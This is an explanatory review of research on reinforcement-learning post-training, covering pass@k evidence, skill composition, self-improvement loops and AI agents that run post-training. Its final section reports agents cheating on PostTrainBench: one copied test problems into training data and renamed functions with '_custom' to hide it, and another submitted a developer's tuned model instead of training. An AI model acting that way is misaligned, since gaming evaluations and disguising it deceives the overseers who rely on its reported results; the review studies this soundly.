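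Some of ProRL's most impressive gains were in reliability. On one set of graph-coloring puzzles, it scored 96 percent with one attempt, compared with 12 percent for the starting model, but both models solved every puzzle with 2,048 attempts. On puzzles about counting legs, ProRL scored 28 percent with one attempt and the starting model 4 percent, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30 percent and the starting model 40 percent. ProRL kept its lead on three other kinds of puzzle through the largest number of attempts tested, and 39 of the 48 problems it newly solved were outside mathematics. Long training therefore seems to have added some new ability, mostly on unusual tasks, while leaving the model unable to solve a larger number of problems elsewhere.

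*BroRL* (2025) reports that ProRL's progress stalled after 3,000 steps and resumed when the model made 512 attempts at each training problem instead of 16. This is plausible because more attempts are more likely to produce rare solutions. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, its chance of at least one success is under 2 percent with 16 attempts and about 40 percent with 512.

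*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues that total pass@256 can hide new abilities. In its experiments, models trained with standard RL solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but no longer solved some that the base model had. The base model might also solve some of the new problems if it tried again, so this comparison needs a control. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60 percent chance of failing 256 times in a row and a 40 percent chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256. In a second experiment, which avoids this difficulty, training only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts raised its total pass@256 above the base model's on hard tests.

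GRPO learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to get around this in three rounds of training. In each round:

1. The model attempted every training problem up to 256 times, which showed how hard each one was for it.
2. The researchers chose ten problems that the model solved only rarely and ten just beyond its reach. A teacher supplied worked solutions, and the model learned from them through SFT.
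3. The model went through RL on problems of suitable difficulty.

Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points, compared with a fall of 0.5 points after ordinary RL. The paper also counts 226 newly solved problems out of 538 that the starting models had failed. That count is less reliable than it looks because, for one model, the paper's percentages imply 53 unsolved problems before training, but it lists 86.

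Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. A reasoning model distilled from a later version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 0 percent on AIME 2024 with one attempt and 16.7 percent with 256, even though Wen and colleagues trusted the same model to judge other models' reasoning. A length limit may have cut off its answers, in which case part of the gain came from learning to finish within the limit. Even if the models did gain new abilities, the teacher supplied the first solutions, so the study shows that RL can build on a little outside help, but not that it found the new solutions by itself.

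### Combining known skills

People often learn by combining things they already know. If RL can teach a model to do this, the model could gain a new ability even though every part is old. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, studied this with artificial functions that change strings of letters, so that the model could not have seen the combinations in pretraining. For example, if $g$ doubles each letter and $f$ reverses the string, then $f(g(x))$ turns "ab" into "aabb" and then into "bbaa".

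The model first learned the separate functions and was then trained with RL on problems that used one function or a combination of two. The project's datasets on Hugging Face also include a test set with combinations of eight. Yuan and colleagues conclude that RL taught the model a new skill, which was to combine functions it already knew.

Other studies also find that RL can extend a model's ability to combine skills, but they differ on what the model needs first. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that had seen two-part problems during SFT learned through RL to solve problems with three to five parts. A model that knew the separate skills but had never seen them combined did not improve at all. *OMEGA* (2025) found that RL on separate mathematical skills usually raised scores on those skills but not on problems that required two of them. *OMEGA* left combined problems out of the training,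 whereas Yuan and colleagues included them, so their results conflict less than they seem to.

Training on combined problems seems to help with longer ones. In *Composition-RL* (2026), models trained on two-part problems did better on three-part problems than models trained with ordinary RL. They scored 69 percent versus 40 at 4 billion parameters, and 80 percent versus 70 at 14 billion. These scores are averages for single attempts, so they don't show whether the models could already solve the longer problems occasionally.

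Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, examined the form of models' solutions as well as their scores. The models had to reach a target number by combining given numbers. With 3, 4, 5 and 7 and a target of 24, one solution is (3 + 5) × (7 − 4) and another is 3 × (5 + (7 − 4)). The first splits the work into two equal parts, while the second nests one step inside another. After RL, the models could use forms absent from training and handle more numbers. They learned the balanced forms first and continued to struggle with deep nesting on the right. These results are evidence that the models were doing something more general than repeating memorized solutions.

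*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* comes closest to a direct test. It used an artificial system of rules for rewriting symbols. Because the researchers knew everything in the pretraining data, they could be sure the model had learned only the basic rules. After RL, the model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. Repeatedly training the model on its own correct answers helped only at first.

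### When RL adds ability

If these results are right, whether RL adds an ability may depend mainly on what the model already knows and how hard the training problems are. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) tested this in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by controlling all the training. They built small models with 100 million parameters and trained them only on artificial word problems, such as calculating the number of animals in a zoo. They measured difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations a problem requires.

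Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. Separate copies of the model were then trained with RL on problems of different difficulty. An answer counted as correct only if the intermediate steps were right too, which ruled out lucky guesses.

On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, no matter how hard the RL training problems were. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. But RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve, raised pass@128 on problems of that difficulty. It also raised pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved and which this training did not include. The largest gain in pass@128 was 42 points.

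The model learned nothing new from training problems that were too easy, and it solved too few of the ones that were too hard. RL also needed some relevant pretraining. When the researchers changed the setting of the problems, RL extended the model's skills to the new setting if that setting made up 1 percent of the pretraining data, but not if it made up 0.1 percent or less.

The experiment suggests that both sides of the debate may be right about different problems. Tests such as GSM8K and MATH resemble material that appears often in pretraining, so RL can add little. The result also explains why long training helped ProRL most on unusual puzzles. The experiment used tiny models and artificial problems, so its exact thresholds won't apply to commercial models. But it refutes the claim that RL can never extend what a model can solve.

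### The same test for agents

*Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) argues formally that a code interpreter lets a model produce results that it could not produce with text alone. That gain comes from the tool, so in a fair test of RL, the models with and without RL training must both have the tool.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, did this with a search tool. They extended pass@k to pass@(k, T), where T is the number of times the model may use the tool in each attempt. T matters because more attempts can't always make up for too few searches in each one. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, a model must usually find out who the director is first.

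They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same 200 questions, one with RL and one with SFT on expert examples. Each model then had 64 attempts at each test question, with up to five rounds of searching per attempt:

| Test (100 questions each) | Original model | SFT | RL | Gained by RL | Lost by RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
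| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On the dependent searches, the RL model scored 33.5 percent with one attempt, slightly below the original model's 36.3 percent, but moved ahead after about four attempts. This is the opposite of the usual pattern in mathematics. Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL expanded what the agent could do.

The numbers are too small to support that conclusion firmly. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur by chance about 22 percent of the time. On the mathematics test, the model gained three problems and lost three without any training in mathematics, which shows how easily results on single problems can change. The comparison with SFT gives stronger evidence. Of the ten dependent questions that only one of the two models solved, the RL model solved nine. A split at least that uneven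 would occur by chance about 2 percent of the time.

Zhai and colleagues' own analysis also suggests that RL changed the model fairly modestly. Neither the original model nor the RL model gained much from more than two rounds of searching, and RL mostly shifted the model towards strategies it already used. In software repair, the results in *SWE-Master* fit the reliability explanation better, because RL's lead over SFT almost disappeared when each model had eight attempts.

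Longer tasks could give different results, because they require a model to combine more skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on tasks that combine skills also improved the separate skills, but training on separate skills was often not enough for the combined tasks. It recommends training tool-using agents on whole workflows instead of single calls. No study of agents has yet combined long tasks, hundreds of attempts and enough problems to show whether RL adds a new ability on long tasks.

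### Whether one success in a thousand is an ability

The debate depends partly on what counts as being able to solve a problem. A language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so in principle a base model can produce any solution. Wu, Xuan and colleagues therefore count a problem as within reach only if the model's chance of solving it exceeds some threshold. Researchers have to choose that threshold, and a test can't detect chances much smaller than one over the number of attempts. With 256 attempts, a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries will most likely fail every time, as will one that solves it once in 100,000 tries. With 4,096 attempts, the first has a 98 percent chance of solving it at least once, and the second has only a 4 percent chance.

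A rare success is useful only if someone can recognize it. A model that finds a proof once in a thousand attempts can still prove the theorem in about a thousand attempts if a proof checker tests each one. But when a patient asks a medical question and no one can check the answers, one correct answer among 999 wrong ones is useless. In that case, RL that makes the correct answer common gives the patient something the base model could not, even if pass@1,000 stays the same.

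Greater reliability can also amount to a new ability when a task has many steps. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right 10 percent of the time. It will complete the whole task about once in ten billion attempts, too rarely for any realistic test to detect. If RL raises the success rate for each step to 90 percent, the model will complete the task about 35 percent of the time, even though it has learned no new step. However, if a program can check each step separately, the base model needs only about ten attempts per step, or about a hundred in all.

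## When training counts as self-improvement

RL makes models more reliable and sometimes extends what they can do. Whether this counts as self-improvement depends on who supplied six inputs to the training: the goal, the tasks, the attempted solutions, the check on whether those solutions are correct, the rule for updating the model, and the decision to keep the result. The table shows who supplied each input for DeepSeek's R1-Zero and for AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind trained in 2017 to play board games.

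| Input | R1-Zero | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | People (correct answers in a set format) | People (winning the game) |
| Tasks | People | The program, by playing against itself |
| Attempts | The model | The program |
| Correctness check | People (reference answers and tests) | People (the rules of the game) |
| Update rule | People | People |
| Decision to keep the result | People | People |

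R1-Zero supplied only the attempts in its training. The "zero" refers to the lack of example solutions. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that such training still depends on questions and answers that people selected. But the attempts were a real contribution, because R1-Zero itself wrote the reasoning that the training reinforced.

AlphaZero also generated its own tasks. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes it as self-improving because it reached superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi given only the rules. It played against itself, so the games got harder as it improved. R1-Zero trained on questions that people had chosen, and a question stops being useful to GRPO once the model always gets it right. Board games also suit self-play unusually well, since the rules of chess generate endless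 new positions and determine who won, while the rules of arithmetic don't determine which problems are worth solving.

Even AlphaZero did not choose its goal or its learning algorithm. If AlphaZero counts as self-improving, a system can qualify without supplying every part of its training, and the useful question is how much it supplied.

### Keeping the attempts that work

The basic loop is older than R1-Zero. In 2022 Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, used it to train GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on questions with known answers:

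1. The model saw a few questions with worked reasoning, then wrote its own reasoning and an answer for every training question.
2. The researchers' software threw away the attempts with wrong answers.
3. For each question the model had got wrong, the software put the right answer in the prompt as a hint and had the model try again. If the new reasoning led to that answer, the software kept the reasoning and removed the hint.
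4. The researchers fine-tuned the original model on everything they had kept. The resulting model then wrote the next round of attempts.

They tested the method on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, and on the word problems of GSM8K:

| Training of GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None, with worked examples in the prompt | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| SFT on the final answers only | 60.0% | 5.8% |
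| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, a model trained with STaR almost matched the 73.0 percent scored by a version of GPT-3 about 30 times larger that had been fine-tuned on the answers. The paper presents STaR as the first technique that lets a pretrained language model repeatedly use its own language ability to "improve itself". By the six inputs, though, STaR is slightly less autonomous than R1-Zero because of the hints. The two methods are also mathematically similar. Zelikman and colleagues show that keeping only correct attempts approximates RL with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The main difference is that GRPO also makes wrong answers less likely, while STaR ignores them.

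Without hints, the loop stops when the model can't solve any new training questions, because it learns nothing from its failures. On addition problems, the model made little progress with numbers of a given length until it could add numbers one digit shorter. With hints, it could learn several lengths at once, and its accuracy on two-digit addition rose from under 1 percent to 32 percent in a single round. GPT-2, a weaker model, could not start the loop even on arithmetic.

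Checking against known answers also lets some bad reasoning through. A CommonsenseQA question has five options, so a guess is right 20 percent of the time, and some of the reasoning that passed just restated the question. When the researchers sampled more varied attempts to collect more correct answers, they also collected more bad reasoning, and the trained models got worse. *EpiCaR* (2026) adds that this kind of training often damages a model's calibration.

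In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) taught GPT-J to use tools without answer keys. They wrote a few examples for each of five tools, including a calculator and a Wikipedia search. The model then inserted tool calls into ordinary web text wherever it predicted that one was likely, and software ran the calls. For example, in the sentence "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed the test", a useful call divides 400 by 1400 just before the "29%".

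The software kept a call only if it made the following words easier to predict:

$$L^- - L^+ \ge \tau$$

Here $L^+$ is the model's prediction loss on the next few tokens when given the call and its result. $L^-$ is the loss without the call, or with the call but no result, whichever is lower. The researchers chose the threshold $\tau$. They then fine-tuned the model on the text containing the remaining calls.

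On ASDiv, a set of arithmetic word problems, the trained model scored 40.4 percent, compared with 14.8 percent when the researchers blocked its tool calls and 7.5 percent for the original GPT-J. GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, scored 14.0 percent without tools. Search produced smaller gains on factual questions, and GPT-3 still scored higher on them.

The model supplied more here than in STaR, because it proposed where to use a tool and its own predictions were used to measure whether the call helped. But it was predicting text that people had written, so people had in effect already supplied the correct answer, such as the "29%". People also had to intervene to get the model to use tools as it had learned to. On one set of questions, it called a tool in only 8.5 percent of cases and scored 19.3 percent. When the researchers made the software start a call whenever that was among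 the ten most likely next tokens, the model called a tool every time and scored 26.3 percent.

Toolformer could not use one tool's output as the input to another or revise a failed search, because the method generated each call separately. It also produced only a few thousand useful calculator calls from more than a million documents.

### When the model is its own judge

In AI feedback, a model's judgment replaces a person's rating. If the judge is a stronger model, the process resembles distillation. In a self-rewarding system, the model being trained judges its own attempts.

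This can work if the model recognizes good answers better than it produces them. Suppose 40 percent of its answers are right, and when judging them it accepts 90 percent of the right ones and 60 percent of the wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, it accepts 36 right ones and 36 wrong ones, so 50 percent of the answers in the training data are right instead of 40 percent. Filtering with an answer key would make it 100 percent. If the model accepted right and wrong answers equally often, the share would stay at 40 percent. And if the model has learned something false, it will tend to make the mistake when answering and accept it when judging, so training will make the mistake more common.

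Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, measured how much a model can improve by training on its own judgments of its answers. They gave Google's Gemma 3 models puzzles, without solutions, about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The solver must work out who is which from what they say. Each model wrote several answers to each puzzle and judged each answer several times, and the researchers kept only fairly consistent verdicts. They then trained the model to favor the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected.

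The training puzzles had two or three people, and the test puzzles had up to eight. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 31.0 percent before training and 40.7, 43.3 and 44.1 percent after one, two and three self-judged rounds. A single round with verdicts from an answer key gave 46.6 percent. When the researchers used the answer key only in the second round, the score reached 53.2 percent.

The later self-judged gains may be even weaker than they look. The researchers tried four levels of strictness for the verdicts in each later round, and the best results were 43.3 percent in the second round and 44.1 percent in the third. The other three settings in the third round scored between 40.4 and 42.6 percent, below the second round's best result.

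How well self-judging worked depended heavily on the model's size. The 1-billion-parameter model rose from 7.8 to 8.4 percent at the best setting and fell at the other three. The 12-billion-parameter model rose from 47.5 to 52.8 percent in a version where it criticized and revised its answers, close to the 53.6 percent it reached with the answer key. So if a model is capable enough, self-judging may work almost as well as an answer key on some tasks, at least for one round.

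Self-judging helped less outside puzzles. On a mixed set of reasoning questions, many without a checkable answer, it raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score on MATH-500 from 75.8 to 77.4 percent and left GSM8K unchanged. Qi and colleagues suspect that the model could not reliably distinguish a sound argument from a merely plausible one. On the puzzles, self-judging improved pass@1 but left pass@32 largely unchanged, so the model mostly became more consistent at solving puzzles it could already solve.

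Some methods reward the model for being confident, or for agreeing with its own most common answer, without an explicit verdict on whether the answer is correct. In the *Spurious Rewards* experiments, rewarding answers at random produced most of the gain that rewarding agreement did, so a large gain from such a method doesn't by itself show that the model judged well.

### Models that write their own problems

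In Absolute Zero, the model writes problems and solves them, and a Python interpreter checks its answers. Each problem involves a program, an input and the output that the program produces. One of the three is hidden, and the model must predict the output, find an input that would produce it, or write a program that fits example inputs and outputs. The model doesn't need to know the answer when it proposes a program and an input, because the interpreter runs the program and records the output.

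The proposer's reward depends on how often the same model, as solver, succeeds. If the solver always succeeds or always fails, the reward is 0. Otherwise it is 1 minus the success rate. A problem solved in two of eight attempts earns 0.75, and one solved in seven of eight earns 0.125. The proposer therefore learns to write problems that are hard but solvable, which are also the problems that give GRPO a training signal.

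Zhao and colleagues report that this raised the average mathematics score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by 10.9 points, and that of its coding version by 15.2, although all the practice was in code. Their best model averaged 1.8 points higher across coding and mathematics than earlier models trained by RL on tens of thousands of questions that people had selected. However, when Qi and colleagues tested the released 7-billion-parameter model on the hardest MATH problems, it scored 32.8 percent, against 49.7 percent for Alibaba's instruction-tuned model of the same size. This shows that the method had not made ordinary post-training unnecessary, but it is not a test of the method, because the two models were trained very differently.

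"Zero data" also needs qualifying, because the model had learned from an enormous amount of human writing in pretraining, and people chose the three types of exercise, the interpreter and the reward formula.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, removed the interpreter as well. They made two copies of one base model, a Challenger that writes questions and a Solver that answers them, and trained each separately. They report that after three rounds, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model gained an average of 3.8 points on general reasoning tests. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) calls R-Zero "ungrounded" because the model produces both the questions and the answers. Its own method shows the Challenger a few human-written examples. *J-Zero* (2026) instead adds a judge alongside the Challenger and Solver.

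The interpreter matters because its output can show that the model is wrong. Suppose the model writes a program that it predicts will print 12, and the program prints 14. Absolute Zero records 14 as the answer, so the model can learn from its mistake. A system without an outside check records whatever answer the model tends to give. If the model is consistently wrong, agreement among its answers only makes the error look more certain.

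An interpreter still can't supply knowledge unrelated to running code. Wei and colleagues argue that a person who learned only from a Python interpreter could master every detail of Python but would never discover how large real programs are organized. They therefore argue that self-play needs contact with a richer part of the world. *Dr. Zero* (2026) uses a search engine for this. Without any human-written questions, one copy of the model writes questions that take different numbers of searches, and another learns to answer them. *Agent0* similarly trains two agents from one base model and gives them tools.

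Wei and colleagues, whose first author also led *SWE-RL*, used real software. They started with a 32-billion-parameter coding model from Meta that had not yet been through RL, and gave it copies of existing programs without descriptions of any bugs. The same model played two roles:

1. As bug writer, it explored a program, worked out how to run its tests and damaged the code so that some tests failed. It also weakened the tests so that they no longer caught the damage.
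2. Software checked that the bug was real, for example by confirming that the tests had passed before and that every changed file contributed to the failure.
3. As repairer, the model saw the damaged program and the missing test requirements, and tried to fix the code.
4. The software ran the full tests. A successful repair earned 1 and a failed one −1. A failed repair could also become a new, more tangled bug for another attempt.

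The model's score rose by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Both benchmarks describe bugs in ordinary language, unlike the tasks the model practiced on. The model also stayed ahead of a copy trained by RL on the same programs with human-written bug descriptions and tests. This is probably the best evidence that tasks a model creates can be as good for training as tasks people prepare.

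The instructions that people wrote still made a large difference, and mattered more than the reward meant to let the model set its own level of difficulty. When the instructions simply asked for a bug, the model tended to change a single line, and training worked worst. It worked better when the researchers told the model to remove substantial pieces of code, and best when they also had it undo past changes recorded in the program's history. The difficulty reward gave a bug 0.82 if a tenth of repair attempts fixed it and 0.1 if half did, but a reward that ignored difficulty worked almost as well. Wei and colleagues suspect that a single noisy success rate gives the model too little to learn from.

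The researchers also had to keep the model from passing the check without solving the problem. Their software restored the original test files before grading a repair, in case the model had edited them. It also deleted the program's history, where the model could have looked up the undamaged code.

In SEAL, the model has some influence over its own training. *The Frontier Must Grow* (Schröder, 2026) describes SEAL as a system in which a model writes its own fine-tuning data and directives. In the other systems, people decided how a result would change the model. But a model can write useless training material as easily as useful material, so a system like SEAL still needs to test whether training on it helped.

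### Gains over repeated rounds

If a model can produce training data for problems slightly harder than those it can solve, it might keep improving indefinitely. Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested one way of doing this in *Compositional Self-Improvement*. The model solves the parts of a hard problem, a fixed rule combines the answers, and the model trains on the combined answer. After each round it moves on to larger problems.

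This worked surprisingly well with very small models. After eight rounds, one that had learned to add numbers of three to seven digits could add numbers of more than 20 digits. Training the model on its direct answers to the larger problems improved it little or not at all. But the experiments also showed three ways the process can fail.

- **Errors in the parts add up.** In a maze task, one starting model solved 79.9 percent of single rooms and another 99.4 percent. After twelve rounds of training on mazes with more and more rooms, they solved 19.4 and 80.9 percent of mazes with 2 to 13 rooms. If errors in different rooms are independent, the weaker model's first combined answer for a five-room maze would be right only 33 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for the stronger one.
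- **The combining rule can be wrong.** To add 1160 and 2245 in blocks of two digits, the model adds 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105. Joining the results gives 33105, but the right answer is 3405. Performance rose at first and then deteriorated until the researchers filtered out sums with a carry between blocks.
- **Some answers never appear in the training data.** The model had to find the longest run of one repeated symbol in a string, and the rule took the longer of the runs found in the two halves. It could never produce a run that crossed the middle and was longer than both. Accuracy fell almost to zero when the true run was three symbols longer than the best run in either half, even though the overall score looked good.

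More realistic tasks showed similar limits. A model that built chains of Unix commands got 88 percent right when it had practiced combining all the commands, but 46 percent when it knew each command and had never practiced combining any of them. In all these experiments, people also helped a lot by supplying the division into parts and the rule for combining them. Finding a useful way to divide up a new research problem may take most of the effort.

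The method was still useful as preparation for RL. On a task that chained five string operations, a model trained with RL alone never found a correct answer and so learned nothing. After brief SFT on combined answers, only 77 percent of which were right, the model improved steadily with RL.

Schröder gave the model an outside check and ran unusually careful tests. The task was to predict what a short program in the language Lua would print. In each round, the current model wrote programs and predicted the output of each one four times. Programs with at least one wrong prediction went into a growing pool, with the Lua interpreter supplying the right output. The researcher then trained a fresh copy of the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B on the whole pool by SFT. These are the average results of four separate runs on 2,340 new test programs:

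| Training | Programs in the pool | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8.3% |
| Round 1 | 300 | 8.7% |
| Round 2 | 900 | 13.8% |
| Round 3 | 2,100 | 16.7% |
| One round, with programs from the untrained model | 2,100 | 14.6% |

The score doubled without human answers or a stronger model, which is real progress. But the untrained model solved at least 47.3 percent of the same test when it could reason before answering. The training therefore taught it to answer quickly some of the questions it could already solve by reasoning first.

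The new test also revealed a flaw in the original one, which contained only programs that the untrained model had failed to predict, 889 in all. Some of those failures were bad luck, so almost any later version would look better on that test. The first round raised the number of correct answers on the original test from 12 to between 92 and 131, but it added only 0.4 points on the new test, which is indistinguishable from zero.

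Earlier versions of the experiment that used RL on the model's own attempts barely changed scores on the original test, though Schröder considers them too narrow to support a general conclusion about RL. Related experiments with the same approach produced no clear gain on larger programming tasks or for a 27-billion-parameter agent.

### Two positions on the word

Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) defend a broad definition in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*. The process must run without continuing human annotation or correction, and each round must build on the results of earlier ones. People may design the process, and it may use outside verifiers, reward models or even teacher models. This definition excludes RLHF that needs new human ratings, but R1-Zero qualifies fairly easily because its model learned over thousands of steps from its own attempts, which software graded.

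This is self-improvement in an ordinary sense. Someone who works through a textbook and checks her work against the answers at the back has taught herself the subject, even though other people wrote the problems and the answers. It counts as self-teaching because she did the work and learned from her own mistakes.

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is skeptical and questions what the "self" refers to. He argues that an automated loop works only as well as the signal people use to replace human judgment, and that a signal like the one used for code may not exist for other tasks. He compares a closed loop without new input to a microphone picking up sound from its own loudspeaker. He accepts that RLVR has made models much better at work with checkable answers, but doubts that this gives them the other abilities they would need to direct their own development.

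A skeptic can also use the textbook example to argue that R1-Zero's training was not self-improvement. The student chose the subject and the book, and she decides when she understands a chapter, but R1-Zero made no such decisions. On this view, it was more like a student whose teacher sets every problem, supplies every answer and decides when the course is over, and who is therefore being taught, however hard she works.

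The broad definition seems too broad if it allows teacher models. An automated process that repeatedly trains a small model on a stronger model's answers would then count as self-improvement, although most of the new ability comes from the stronger one. The narrow position excludes too much. If any human design disqualifies a system, AlphaZero did not improve itself, and hardly any system could.

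Much of the disagreement goes away once the inputs are stated. The model supplied the attempts in all of the systems below, but they differ in where the tasks and the check came from:

| System | Tasks | Correctness check |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero and STaR | People | Answers and tests from people |
| Toolformer | Human text, with tool calls placed by the model | How well the model predicts that text |
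| Self-judging in Qi and colleagues | People | The model |
| Absolute Zero | The model | Python interpreter |
| R-Zero | The model | The model |
| Self-play SWE-RL | The model, using human-written programs | Tests, run by software |
| Lua training in Schröder | The model | Lua interpreter |

Which inputs matter most depends on why someone is asking. If the question is how fast AI could improve, it matters whether people have to repeat their work. People can write an update rule once and use it in thousands of training runs, but they may need new questions whenever a model masters the old ones. A system that writes its own tasks and checks them with an interpreter is limited mainly by computing power. If the concern is control, the goal and the decision to keep the result matter more, and people retained both in all these experiments.

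R1-Zero thus counts as self-improvement only to a low degree. It trained on its own attempts, but it did not supply the tasks, the check on its answers or the training design. Absolute Zero and self-play SWE-RL count to a clearly higher degree. R-Zero supplies still more of its own training, but its reported gains are modest, and nothing outside the model checks its answers.

### The further test for recursion

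Self-improvement is recursive only if it also makes the system better at producing the next improvement. Hao Wu, Fan Xu and colleagues emphasize in their survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) that repeating the same procedure is not enough. Similarly, a person who lifts weights every day can get stronger without getting better at designing training programs.

The skill that improves therefore has to be one that the next round of training uses. R1-Zero meets this condition in a limited way. As it got better at mathematics, it could sometimes solve problems it had always failed, and GRPO could then use them to train it further. But better mathematics did not change GRPO or produce new problems. R1-Zero also wrote the first drafts of the reasoning examples for its successor, R1, but people filtered and rewrote them. Absolute Zero also trains the model to write problems, so there is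 more room for recursion.

A fair test compares the improved model with the original as a producer of improvements. Let both models create training material with the same budget, train identical copies of the original model on each set, and compare the copies. If $m_0$ is the original model, $m_1$ the improved one, and $G(m)$ the gain from training a copy of $m_0$ on material from $m$, recursion requires

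$$G(m_1) > G(m_0).$$

Using the original model as the learner both times matters. Otherwise the improved model might score higher simply because it started higher.

Schröder's experiment comes close to this test. Training on programs from successive models raised the score by 8.4 points, and training on the same number of programs from the untrained model raised it by 6.3. The 2.1-point difference has a 95 percent interval from −0.2 to 4.6, so it could be zero. The repeated rounds also used 57 percent more training steps. Most of the gain evidently came from more checked examples, whichever model had written them.

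In Self-play SWE-RL, a model that kept writing new bugs as it improved did better than one that only repaired bugs saved from earlier runs. We would expect this result if the self-improvement were recursive, but the first model also practiced writing bugs, which requires it to understand programs and their tests. The experiment can't separate the benefit of that practice from the benefit of having a better bug writer.

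Even a clear result would not mean that progress was speeding up, which requires the gains to grow from round to round for the same resources. In the puzzle experiments by Qi and colleagues, three rounds of self-judging added 9.7, 2.6 and 0.8 points. Schröder's rounds added about 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2 points per hundred new programs. Hao Wu and colleagues conclude in their survey that, in limited settings, some systems have improved how they produce later updates, but that no study has yet established reliably accelerating self-improvement.

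## AI systems that do the work of training

Even when a model writes its own problems, people usually design the training. They choose the data and the method, write the code, and work out what to change when a run goes wrong. AI agents, which are models that run commands and act on the results over many steps, can now do some of this work. An agent that does it well could help build its own successor.

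### Ten hours on one chip

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents can carry out post-training on their own. Each agent received a small base model, a target test, internet access and one Nvidia H100 chip for ten hours. It got no training code or data. It could choose any method, but the rules forbade it to train on the test questions, change the grading software or fine-tune a different model. There were 28 tasks, one for each pairing of four base models (up to 4 billion parameters each) with seven tests.

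In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to make Google's base model Gemma-3-4B better at writing short Python functions. It first tested the base model on a small sample, where the model scored 0 percent. The agent then found a public dataset, wrote a filter to remove test problems and started training on 203,000 examples. After almost six hours, training hit a time limit with 38 percent done. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and fixed an error caused by a missing file, and the trained model scored 28.7 percent. A last round of training with 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3 percent. The agent's usage cost $4.62, not counting the chip.

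In March 2026, the best agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, scored 23.2 percent overall. That was more than double the 9.9 percent scored by Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. The base models scored 7.5 percent before training, and the versions their developers had tuned scored 51.1 percent.

But much of the rise from 7.5 percent came from better formatting. The base models scored 18.1 percent without further training when the researchers put worked examples in the prompt. Opus 4.6's lead over that figure came entirely from BFCL, a function-calling test, where it raised the average score from under 2 to 76 percent. On the other six tests combined, the models it trained did slightly worse than the base models given examples.

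The agents also made little use of RL. Every agent relied mainly on SFT, and only those running Claude models tried RL, always using GRPO after a first stage of SFT. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used RL on a third of its tasks and Opus 4.6 on 3 percent.

AI agents sometimes tuned models to score higher on function calling than the developers' own tuned versions. GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought Gemma-3-4B to 89 percent on the BFCL test, compared with 67 percent for Google's version. However, the agent trained the model only for this test, while Google was training a general assistant. The agent also often trained on BFCL's test questions, which the dataset's publishers had stored under the label "train". A language model checked each run for cheating, and flagged runs received the base model's score, so the 89 percent presumably comes from a run that passed.

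Other cheating looked more deliberate. In a wider audit, the judge raised 23 flags for contamination across five agents, including 12 in Opus 4.6's 84 runs. In one case, Opus 4.6 put test problems into the training data and added "_custom" to the function names, which made the copying harder to detect. An agent running Kimi K2.5 gave up on training after repeated failures and submitted the developer's tuned model instead. Training on the test distorts the score, and it also destroys the information that someone designing training needs to decide what to try next.

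Scores have risen a good deal since March. The benchmark's team released a version hardened against cheating in July 2026, and *TrainExplorer* (2026) gives later results, including those of its own system, which runs on the open-weight model GLM-5.2. Here they are next to the March figures:

| Test | Base models with examples | Opus 4.6, March | GPT-5.6 Sol | TrainExplorer | Developers' versions |
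|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 5.1% | 5.0% | 7.5% | 11.4% | 29.2% |
| GSM8K | 45.0% | 41.0% | 69.5% | 78.5% | 87.0% |
| GPQA | 22.6% | 25.5% | 30.1% | 31.8% | 36.2% |
| HumanEval (Python functions) | 31.5% | 24.7% | 64.0% | 59.0% | 71.5% |
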